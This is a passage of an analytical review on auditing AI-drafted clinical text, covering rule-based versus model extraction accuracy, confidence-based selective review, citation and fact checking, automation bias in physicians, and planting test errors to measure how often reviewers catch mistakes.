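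A repeatable result can still be wrong. Three doctors checked the model's output against the source text but skipped the rules' output because it was "deterministic" and "auditable". The 99.8% accuracy reported for allergies therefore covers less than 1% of the allergy sections. A rule that misread one common phrase could put the same error into thousands of records without changing the published accuracy, so someone still has to audit the rules' output.

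In the output they checked, the doctors found 231 omissions, 157 wrong details such as doses or categories, 42 changes of meaning and 14 fabrications. If errors were independent, 97.2% accuracy per drug would leave an error in about a quarter of ten-drug lists.

### Choosing what a person reviews

With error rates like these, a hospital might have a person review only the doubtful items. Shetty, Goldman and Filkov (2026) tried this with chest X-ray reports in *RadAnnotate*. They trained four small models to label body parts, present findings, absent findings, and uncertain findings such as "possible edema". They set a confidence threshold for each type of label, and the software accepts an item without review if nearly all of its labels pass.

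| | Loose thresholds | Strict thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted without review | 90% | 55% |
| Match with expert labels, accepted items | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| Match with expert labels, items sent to review | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| Estimated share of errors sent to review | 20% | 70% |

The last row is a rough calculation from the other rows and assumes that items contain similar numbers of labels. It corresponds to c in the formula for errors that remain after review. With loose thresholds, even a perfect reviewer would leave about four-fifths of the errors uncorrected.

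Uncertain findings did not reach the lowest target at any threshold, so the researchers send every report that contains one to a person. That seems wise, because the rule doesn't rely on the model's confidence in the labels it handles worst.

The estimated time saving of 55% is less certain. The paper calls the 255 test items reports, but they appear to be single sentences, and a typical report has four or five sentences. If each sentence independently had a 55% chance of passing, only 5% to 9% of whole reports would avoid review. The saving would hold only if experts could judge the flagged sentences without reading the rest.

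The work can also be divided by type of field. *Who Fails Where?* (Li, Deslandes and colleagues, 2026) compared a research assistant with models small enough to run on a local computer. Each filled in 185 fields from each of 49 ultrasound reports on endometriosis, a disease in which tissue like the lining of the womb grows elsewhere.

The best model did well on dates (97.3%) and numbers (92.7%), but much worse on categories (77.3%), where it had to interpret negation and clinical terms. The assistant rarely misunderstood the clinical content but made data-entry mistakes, such as failing to split a three-dimensional measurement across three fields. Li and colleagues therefore suggest automatic checks for the structured fields and human review for the rest.

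The idea is reasonable but would save the reviewer little work here, because only eight of the fields were dates or numbers. The assistant was also more accurate overall, at 98.4% compared with 86.0%, or about 3 wrong fields per report instead of 26. The rules might be more useful for checking the assistant, since software can easily detect that two of three measurement fields are empty.

### What a citation proves

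Suppose the discharge draft for the heart-failure patient links its invented cardiology appointment to last year's cardiology letter. The link answers only one of three questions an auditor might ask, though it looks reassuring.

| Question | How to answer it | In this example |
|---|---|---|
| Does a citation exist? | Look for the link | Yes |
| Does the source support the statement? | Read the letter | No, it mentions no appointment |
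| What did the reviewer check? | Look at a log of sources opened and edits made | Unknown, if the hospital keeps only the signed note |

Software can easily confirm that a link to a source works, but it is harder to judge whether the source supports the statement. In the bowel cancer study, the model attached real quotations to the wrong findings. A source can also support a statement that is out of date, as the admission note listing ibuprofen does.

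There is very little evidence about what reviewers check. The closest comes from *Verifiable Summarization of Electronic Health Records Using Large Language Models*, in which eight physicians answered questions about heart-failure patients. When they had a summary with its sources listed at the end, they relied on it alone for 69.5% of the questions. They did so for 83% of questions about heart procedures, but for only 28% of those about reasons to avoid a common type of heart drug.

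The physicians answered correctly 88.0% of the time when they relied on the summary and 86.4% when they used the record alone, so relying on the summary did no visible harm. They said they valued the references, though some wanted to see a source by hovering over the text instead of scrolling to the end.

A hospital could log which sources a doctor opens before signing. The log would show that she opened a cardiology letter, for example, but not whether she read it. Requiring doctors to click every link would probably produce a lot of clicks without increasing reading much.

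### Checking text against the record

Software can do some of that reading. *VeriFact* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that splits a hospital summary into short statements, retrieves the most relevant facts from the patient's notes for each one, and has a language model decide whether the notes support it. In one example, a summary attributed a patient's intubation to worsening septic shock. The system flagged the statement because, according to the notes, the patient was intubated for a procedure. A link to those notes would have confirmed that the patient was intubated, but not the reason given in the summary.

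The team had three clinicians label each of 13,290 statements, which took 1,618 hours, or about two and a half minutes per label. At that rate, one person would need over an hour to check the 30 statements in the summary with the breathing tube, whereas the residents at NYU had three minutes to edit a draft.

VeriFact agreed with the clinicians' consensus on up to 92.7% of statements, while clinicians agreed with each other on at most 88.5%. I don't think this supports Chung and colleagues' suggestion that VeriFact checks facts better than the average clinician, because agreement between two people understates how accurate each of them is. Two clinicians who agree on 88.5% of yes-or-no questions could each be correct about 94% of the time, slightly above VeriFact's 92.7%. Flatiron's VALID was designed to avoid this problem.

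The clinicians also agreed least on the most important statements, those that at least one of them labelled "not supported". They agreed on only 31% to 34% of these, compared with 66% to 89% of the statements that at least one labelled "supported".

VeriFact checks the statements in the text, so it would not detect the missing blood test. *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* describes a method that can detect omissions. Clinicians list the key facts for a case, and several models vote on whether the summary contains each one. The vote agreed with a panel of seven physicians (kappa 0.81) at least as well as a single expert did (0.67). But clinicians have to write a list for every case, so the method is better suited to testing a system than to checking each note.

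Other checkers give the whole summary a score. *Artificial Authority*, a review of such systems, describes one that took 22 seconds, compared with about ten minutes for a physician, and whose scores closely matched clinicians'. Scores like these could help a hospital notice when quality drops after a software update, but they are less useful to a doctor who needs to know which sentence to fix.

### When accuracy and auditability conflict

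Structure improves both accuracy and auditability when code can work out or look up a definite answer, such as a date or the active ingredient of a brand-name drug. Retrieval can also improve both, because a weaker model does better with a few relevant passages than with a long chart, and the auditor has less to read.

Accuracy and auditability conflict when the structured format has no place for what the clinician wrote. "Halve the furosemide if she gets dizzy" doesn't fit a table with one dose and one date. A pipeline that forces it into the table produces an entry that is easy to trace but wrong. Schwethelm and colleagues avoided this by copying the hospital course unchanged. Amazon faced a similar trade-off. T5 wrote better directions than MEDIC in cases where both wrote them, but MEDIC's errors were easier to trace because it worked in separate stages.

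Adding instructions to the prompt also has a drawback. Schwethelm and colleagues found that each extra rule made their models more likely to overcomplicate simple cases.

Newer models have narrowed the accuracy gap for some tasks. They rarely invent facts when they answer questions about a chart, though they still leave out a lot, and the better ones gain less from retrieval. It is unclear whether the gap has narrowed for date arithmetic, because that comparison used language models from 2024. The appendicitis study used 2026 models, but its predictor had an advantage because it was trained on similar patients.

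Auditors need a record of how a model reached each answer, even if the model is rarely wrong. If a current model gets 999 of 1,000 follow-up dates right, explaining the wrong one still requires the phrase the model used, the visit date and the calculation. A language model that calls a calculator can produce the same record as a fixed pipeline if the hospital stores each step.

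## The arguments for and against keeping a clinician in the loop

The main reason to keep a clinician in the loop is that a clinician who reads the output first might stop an error before it reaches a patient, whereas a complete record lets an auditor explain the error afterward. Supporters and critics of this review mostly agree that clinicians miss errors, but they disagree about whether it is still worthwhile and whether relying on it leads hospitals to accept worse software.

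### What a clinician can add

A clinician can add what a model's draft leaves out. TechTarget's *Gen AI patient portal messages OK, but need human review* describes a test in which six radiation oncologists edited GPT-4's replies to 100 invented patient questions. The drafts gave patients more background than the doctors' own replies did, but usually didn't tell them what to do, so the doctors added instructions. Danielle Bitterman, one of the researchers, calls a human in the loop "an essential safety step". She also warns that doctors may miss more errors as they come to rely on the drafts.

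A doctor who has just seen the patient can also check the draft against memory, which probably helped doctors in the children's emergency department catch most of the unsupported additions. Their result supports review by someone who knows the patient, but gives much less support to review by an abstractor who never met the patient or by a nurse who clears a colleague's messages under California's exemption.

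People can also notice errors that no rule anticipated, such as the invented appointment in the heart-failure example. But one of the best real examples came from specialists who weren't approving single entries. They realised that Flatiron's definition of progression missed cases that showed up only in PSA results. Finding this kind of error takes time and a view of many outputs at once, and a periodic audit provides both better than having a clinician sign every note.

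Supporters also want a named person to answer for each output. A hospital can do this without having a doctor read everything, by making the doctor responsible for the system and having them check a sample of its outputs. The signing doctor doesn't have to carry all the responsibility either. Vaidya (2026) reports in *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* that the American Medical Association now assigns separate responsibilities to physicians, developers and healthcare organisations.

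### Does review preserve skill?

Supporters of review argue that staying involved keeps clinicians able to work without the software. They have to do so when it crashes or when a hospital switches it off, as Stanford did with its discharge-drafting tool.

The evidence from colonoscopy is discouraging. Doctors use this examination to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into bowel cancer. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews a study of colonoscopies before and after AI software that marks possible growths came into routine use. Doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of examinations before the software arrived, and in 22.4% of those they later did without it. Different patients or heavier workloads in the later period could explain some of the drop.

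Those doctors stayed in the loop throughout, carrying out every examination themselves and deciding what to remove. If their unaided skill really did decline, approving a machine's suggestions isn't enough to maintain it, and regular practice without the software would be a better remedy. *Hospitals face a new AI dilemma* (Diaz, 2026) reports that hospitals are adopting safeguards to preserve physicians' skills and independent judgement.

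The software also helps while it is on. In two randomised trials that Sánchez cites, it raised the share of examinations in which doctors found adenomas by about 9 and 14 percentage points. If those gains and the 6-point loss applied to the same doctors, the software would have to be off for about 60% of examinations before the loss outweighed the gain. This calculation doesn't account for the possibility that less skilled doctors may also be worse at catching the software's mistakes.

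Trainees may be at greater risk because they have no earlier skill to fall back on. Liu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, call this "never-skilling". A junior doctor who has only ever edited discharge drafts may never learn to decide what belongs in a summary, and so won't notice what a draft leaves out. Hospitals could have trainees write some summaries from scratch, though this would use up some of the time the software saves.

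### Watching for rare errors

Critics argue that human vigilance is an unreliable way to keep AI safe. Adler-Milstein, Redelmeier and Wachter (2024) make this case in *The limits of clinician vigilance as an AI safety bulwark*, but they don't propose removing clinicians. They want hospitals to design the work so that clinicians' vigilance is more effective, rather than just telling them to pay attention.

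The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality describes a "vigilance decrement", in which clinicians become less watchful if a model rarely makes mistakes. The decrement adds to the low-prevalence effect and builds up over months of good drafts. Christopher Myers, a professor at Johns Hopkins, says in Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Rx* (2025) that the technology risks placing an "almost superhuman" burden on physicians.

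Fluent text makes oversight harder still. Hunton and colleagues point out that clinicians tend to consult a model about problems outside their expertise, where they are least able to judge its answer. A model also rarely challenges the clinician's reasoning, as a colleague might by expressing doubt or asking a follow-up question. This concern applies more when a model gives advice than when it drafts notes, since a doctor who signs a visit note usually understands the case.

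Review is still useful even if doctors miss most errors. If they catch a third of the dangerous errors in their drafts, a third fewer reach patients. The vigilance argument is a reason not to assume that review catches nearly everything, but critics need further evidence to show that a hospital would be better off without it.

### People and AI together

The broadest evidence on whether people and AI perform better together than alone comes from *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024). It pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.23 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39).

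Expecting a person and an AI together to outperform the better of the two alone is a demanding standard. The combinations usually did better than people alone. A hospital deciding whether to give doctors a tool needs to compare the combination with doctors alone, while one deciding whether to remove the doctor needs to compare it with the AI alone.

Combining people with AI gave better results than either alone when people were better at the task, but worse results than the AI alone when the AI was better, probably because people overrode good answers about as readily as bad ones. Combinations also did better at creating content than at making decisions. A clinical text pipeline involves both, because the clinician writes a note from a draft and decides whether to accept each statement.

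These experiments were published between January 2020 and June 2023, so few of them tested systems similar to current language models. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2026) reanalysed the same studies and found that most never told participants whether their answers were right. Explanations from the AI were associated with worse joint performance in studies without this feedback, and with better joint performance in studies that provided it. Other differences between the studies could explain this result. Doctors who edit drafts usually lack such feedback, since they seldom learn which errors they missed.

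### Doctors who received wrong advice

In several newer experiments, researchers knowingly gave doctors wrong advice. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), 44 physicians in Pakistan had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Half could consult ChatGPT-4o's unaltered recommendations, while the other half could consult versions in which the researchers had planted errors in three cases.

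Physicians who received advice with planted errors in three of six cases scored 14.0 percentage points lower for diagnostic reasoning than the other group, after statistical adjustment (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). They put the right diagnosis first in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% in the other group. If the two groups did equally well on the three cases without errors, the physicians who got wrong advice were right about 62% of the time on the other three.

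The trial had no group without AI, so some of the gap may be due to the loss of good advice rather than harm from bad advice. Some of these physicians might have misdiagnosed the same cases unaided. Other studies did include that comparison, such as a simulation with 223 health professionals, cited by Liu, Han and colleagues, in which wrong recommendations lowered accuracy significantly below what people achieved alone.

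Experience only partly protects clinicians from being misled by wrong AI suggestions. In a mammography experiment that Sánchez reviews, inexperienced readers classified about 80% of scans correctly when the AI's suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82% and 46%.

Showing doctors the model's reasoning may not help either. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* (2025) had physicians answer first on their own, then after seeing a model's response, and again after seeing its reasoning. When the response was biased, their second answers often stayed the same or got worse, and seeing the reasoning didn't correct this. The physicians also rated the biased responses lower, so they seem to have sensed a problem they couldn't fix. The confidence intervals are very wide, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

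Doctors can also underuse a model. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), physicians with access to GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it 74%, while the model alone scored 92%. The officers in Kenya who ignored correct red alerts had the same problem. A reviewer who indiscriminately rejects more of a model's output will catch more errors but also discard more correct text.

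One trial in real clinics found no sign that doctors were copying a chatbot wholesale. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (2026) compared the notes of doctors who had a chatbot's help with the notes of those who didn't. A program trained to tell the two sets apart did little better than guessing, and the groups didn't differ significantly in history-taking, examination, diagnosis, tests or treatment. But doctors who ignored the chatbot would have produced the same result, and the test wasn't designed to show what doctors do when the chatbot's output is wrong.

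### From diagnosis to checking text

Nearly all of these trials concern diagnosis, and there are reasons to expect both better and worse results when doctors check text. A doctor can often tell whether a draft is right by opening the chart, but the chart may not settle a difficult diagnosis. Errors in text should therefore be easier to catch, provided that the doctor checks the chart.

In other respects the trials were easier than ordinary work. The physicians in Pakistan had an average of twelve and a half minutes per case, while the residents at NYU had three minutes to edit each summary. Half of the cases had planted errors, far more than a usable drafting tool would produce. A doctor also has to form an opinion to diagnose a case, but not to approve a draft.

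In the closest evidence on text, physicians corrected each of the four wrong replies to patients only 25% to 35% of the time, which is less favourable than the 62% in the diagnosis trial. Four errors are too few to show that checking text is harder in general, but they give no reason to think it is easier. The diagnosis trials are useful mainly because they show that training and experience don't remove the problem. They can't be used to estimate how often clinicians catch errors in discharge summaries or scribe notes.

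### When a required check excuses a weak system

Another objection concerns how a review requirement affects the institution that adopts it. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Ben Green surveyed 41 policies that call for people to oversee government algorithms. He argues that people can't do the oversight these policies require, so the policies make faulty systems look acceptable and let vendors and agencies shift blame to the systems' operators.

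A hospital that overestimates how many errors its doctors catch may approve software that makes too many. For example, a hypothetical hospital will tolerate one dangerous error per 1,000 signed notes. It assumes that doctors catch 95% of such errors, so it approves software that makes 20 per 1,000. If doctors actually catch a third, about 13 reach patients. Had the hospital known the real catch rate, it would have rejected any software that made more than 1.5 per 1,000.

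Green would replace this assumption with a duty on the institution. Before adopting a system, an agency would have to justify using it at all and provide evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public would then review both. A hospital could gather such evidence by measuring how often its doctors catch the system's errors during a pilot.

His argument is about government decisions and does not fully apply to clinical text. Doctors' own notes also contain errors, so a flawed drafting tool with weak review could still be better than no tool. His argument is strongest where officials cite review as the answer to a tool's known faults, as Ontario did with its AI scribes.

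*Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon et al., 2026) applies a similar criticism to medicine. In its example, an AI tool flags a thyroid lump as probable cancer, but the doctor thinks it is a harmless cyst. Accepting the flag may lead to an unnecessary biopsy. Overriding it means documenting the reasons, reassuring the patient and risking a lawsuit if the tool was right. The doctor is formally free to disagree but has a strong incentive to go along. Text drafts create a milder form of this incentive, because correcting a draft takes more work than approving it with one click.

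Green also draws on the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's old point that if an organisation automates a task because the machine does it better than people, it is odd to ask a person to judge whether the machine did it correctly. This is a serious problem for diagnosis but less so for text, since someone who writes worse summaries than a model can still check a dose against the chart.

The law professor W. Nicholson Price II argues that, for now, regulators and hospitals should give reviewing clinicians narrow, clearly defined roles, with training and support, according to a summary in The Regulatory Review, *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026). In the longer term, he argues, they should evaluate systems as independent tools that can work without constant clinician oversight, including in places with few medical resources, where patients might otherwise receive no care.

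Sánchez describes a precedent from eye screening, a trial of software that checks people with diabetes for eye damage without a specialist reading the images. In 900 people, it had a sensitivity of 87.2% and a specificity of 90.7%, which met the targets set in advance for the FDA. But that software checks for one condition with a known set of possible results. A discharge summary contains dozens of statements and can omit any number of others, so a comparable test of summaries would be much harder to design.

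### Better models, rarer errors

As models improve, reviewers have fewer errors to catch, but the remaining ones are harder to notice, partly because developers tend to fix the obvious ones first. The table uses invented figures for 1,000 notes and assumes, as before, that reviewers introduce an error into 1% of the correct notes they open.

| | Older model | Better model |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong notes before review | 50 | 10 |
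| Catch rate | 60% | 20% |
| Wrong notes that reviewers correct | 30 | 2 |
| Wrong notes that reviewers miss | 20 | 8 |
| Correct notes that reviewers spoil | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Wrong notes after review | 29.5 | 17.9 |

Patients are better off with the newer, more accurate model, even though reviewers have become much worse at catching errors. With the older model, reviewers read 33 notes for each one they corrected, compared with 500 for the newer one.

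Review reduces the older model's wrong notes from 50 to 29.5 but increases the better model's from 10 to 17.9. That result depends on the 1% rate of new errors, which is a guess, and on counting every error equally. If the better model's two corrected notes would each have killed someone and the new errors are minor, review is still worthwhile. A hospital can't tell whether review helps without measuring both the errors that reviewers remove and the ones they add.

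Could a better model leave more errors in the signed notes? Only if the loss of vigilance outweighs the improvement. If E₁ is the old number of errors, d₁ the old catch rate and E₂ the new number of errors, fewer errors will reach patients whenever

E₂ < E₁(1 − d₁)

even if reviewers stop catching anything (and leaving aside the errors they add). Where doctors catch only a third of errors, any improvement of more than a third is enough. Where pharmacists catch 90%, the software would have to eliminate more than 90% of errors to give the same guarantee. So complacency is most dangerous where human review currently works well.

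### Reviewing some outputs and auditing the rest

Many people favour something between universal review and no review. The 2026 review *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* suggests that hospitals might need only to audit administrative tasks afterwards, while decisions about diagnosis and treatment need stronger checks in advance.

The largest test of a similar idea is MASAI, a breast-screening trial in Sweden. Software scored each mammogram for risk, and radiologists read the highest-risk scans twice and most others once. In the comparison group, two radiologists read every scan. Sánchez reports that among nearly 106,000 women, the risk-based approach found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women instead of 5.0 and cut radiologists' reading by 44%. Cancers that surfaced between screenings, which include ones the readers had missed, were no more common than in the comparison group.

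The software also marked suspicious areas, so the results can't all be attributed to the routing. Every scan still had at least one human reader, so the trial doesn't show that it is safe to leave low-risk outputs unread. A missed cancer also becomes apparent eventually, whereas an allergy missing from a note may go unnoticed for years.

The main weakness of selective review is that it misses errors the model is confident about. T5's confidence score stayed high on the prescriptions it got wrong, and GSK's uncertainty measure tended to be lower when the output was wrong. No one reviews an unflagged error, and the next clinician may trust the text more because it passed the check.

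One remedy for automation bias is to show clinicians other models' ratings of a recommendation. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 physicians six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, with planted errors in three of the recommendations. Half of the physicians also saw the model's benchmark accuracy and, for each case, a score and a traffic light based on ratings by three models from different families. These physicians scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

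This is encouraging evidence for flagging, though it can't show whether the traffic light or the accuracy figure made the difference. The test may also have been easy for the other models because the researchers inserted the errors by hand, so there was no particular reason for the three raters to make the same ones. Models trained on similar text may share a mistake that arises naturally, and the light would then be green despite the mistake.

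Hospitals therefore also need to audit unflagged outputs, though finding rare errors this way takes a lot of reading. If one unflagged note in 1,000 contains a dangerous error, auditors have to read about 3,000 notes to have a 95% chance of reading at least one that does.

*AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (Yesil, 2026) describes a review of 12 studies of clinical AI deployments. Nearly all of the projects involved doctors in development and testing, but none of the studies reported a formal mechanism for ongoing clinician oversight after launch. The title overstates this finding, since 12 studies are a small sample and a hospital may have oversight that a study doesn't mention. Still, a plan that replaces review with auditing needs someone to do the auditing, and these studies give no evidence that anyone was assigned to it.

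### Testing reviewers with planted errors

Both arguments depend on how often clinicians catch the model's errors. The most direct way to measure this is to plant known errors in the text they review. Airports do this with baggage screeners by inserting fake images of weapons into X-rays. No hospital seems to have published results from doing it routinely with clinical text.

Suppose a department has 40 doctors who each sign 20 drafted notes a day, and the software plants an error in one of every 200 notes. That makes four planted errors a day, or 100 in five working weeks, which is enough to estimate the department's catch rate to within about 10 percentage points. Each doctor would see a planted error only once every ten working days, so estimating one doctor's catch rate with the same precision would take about four years. The method is therefore useful for judging the system, including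 the time doctors have for review, but poorly suited to ranking individual doctors.

Errors planted in drafts to test whether doctors catch them have to resemble the software's real errors. A department that planted only wrong doses would not learn how often doctors miss omissions. To test that, it could remove a true statement, such as an allergy or a follow-up test, from some drafts and count how often doctors put it back. The software would have to restore anything they missed before the note took effect. If that step failed, the note would contain a real error.

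Feedback on planted errors might also make reviewers better, and that benefit should grow as models improve. If real errors fall to one in 1,000 notes, adding five planted errors gives a doctor six to find instead of one, and more reason to keep looking.
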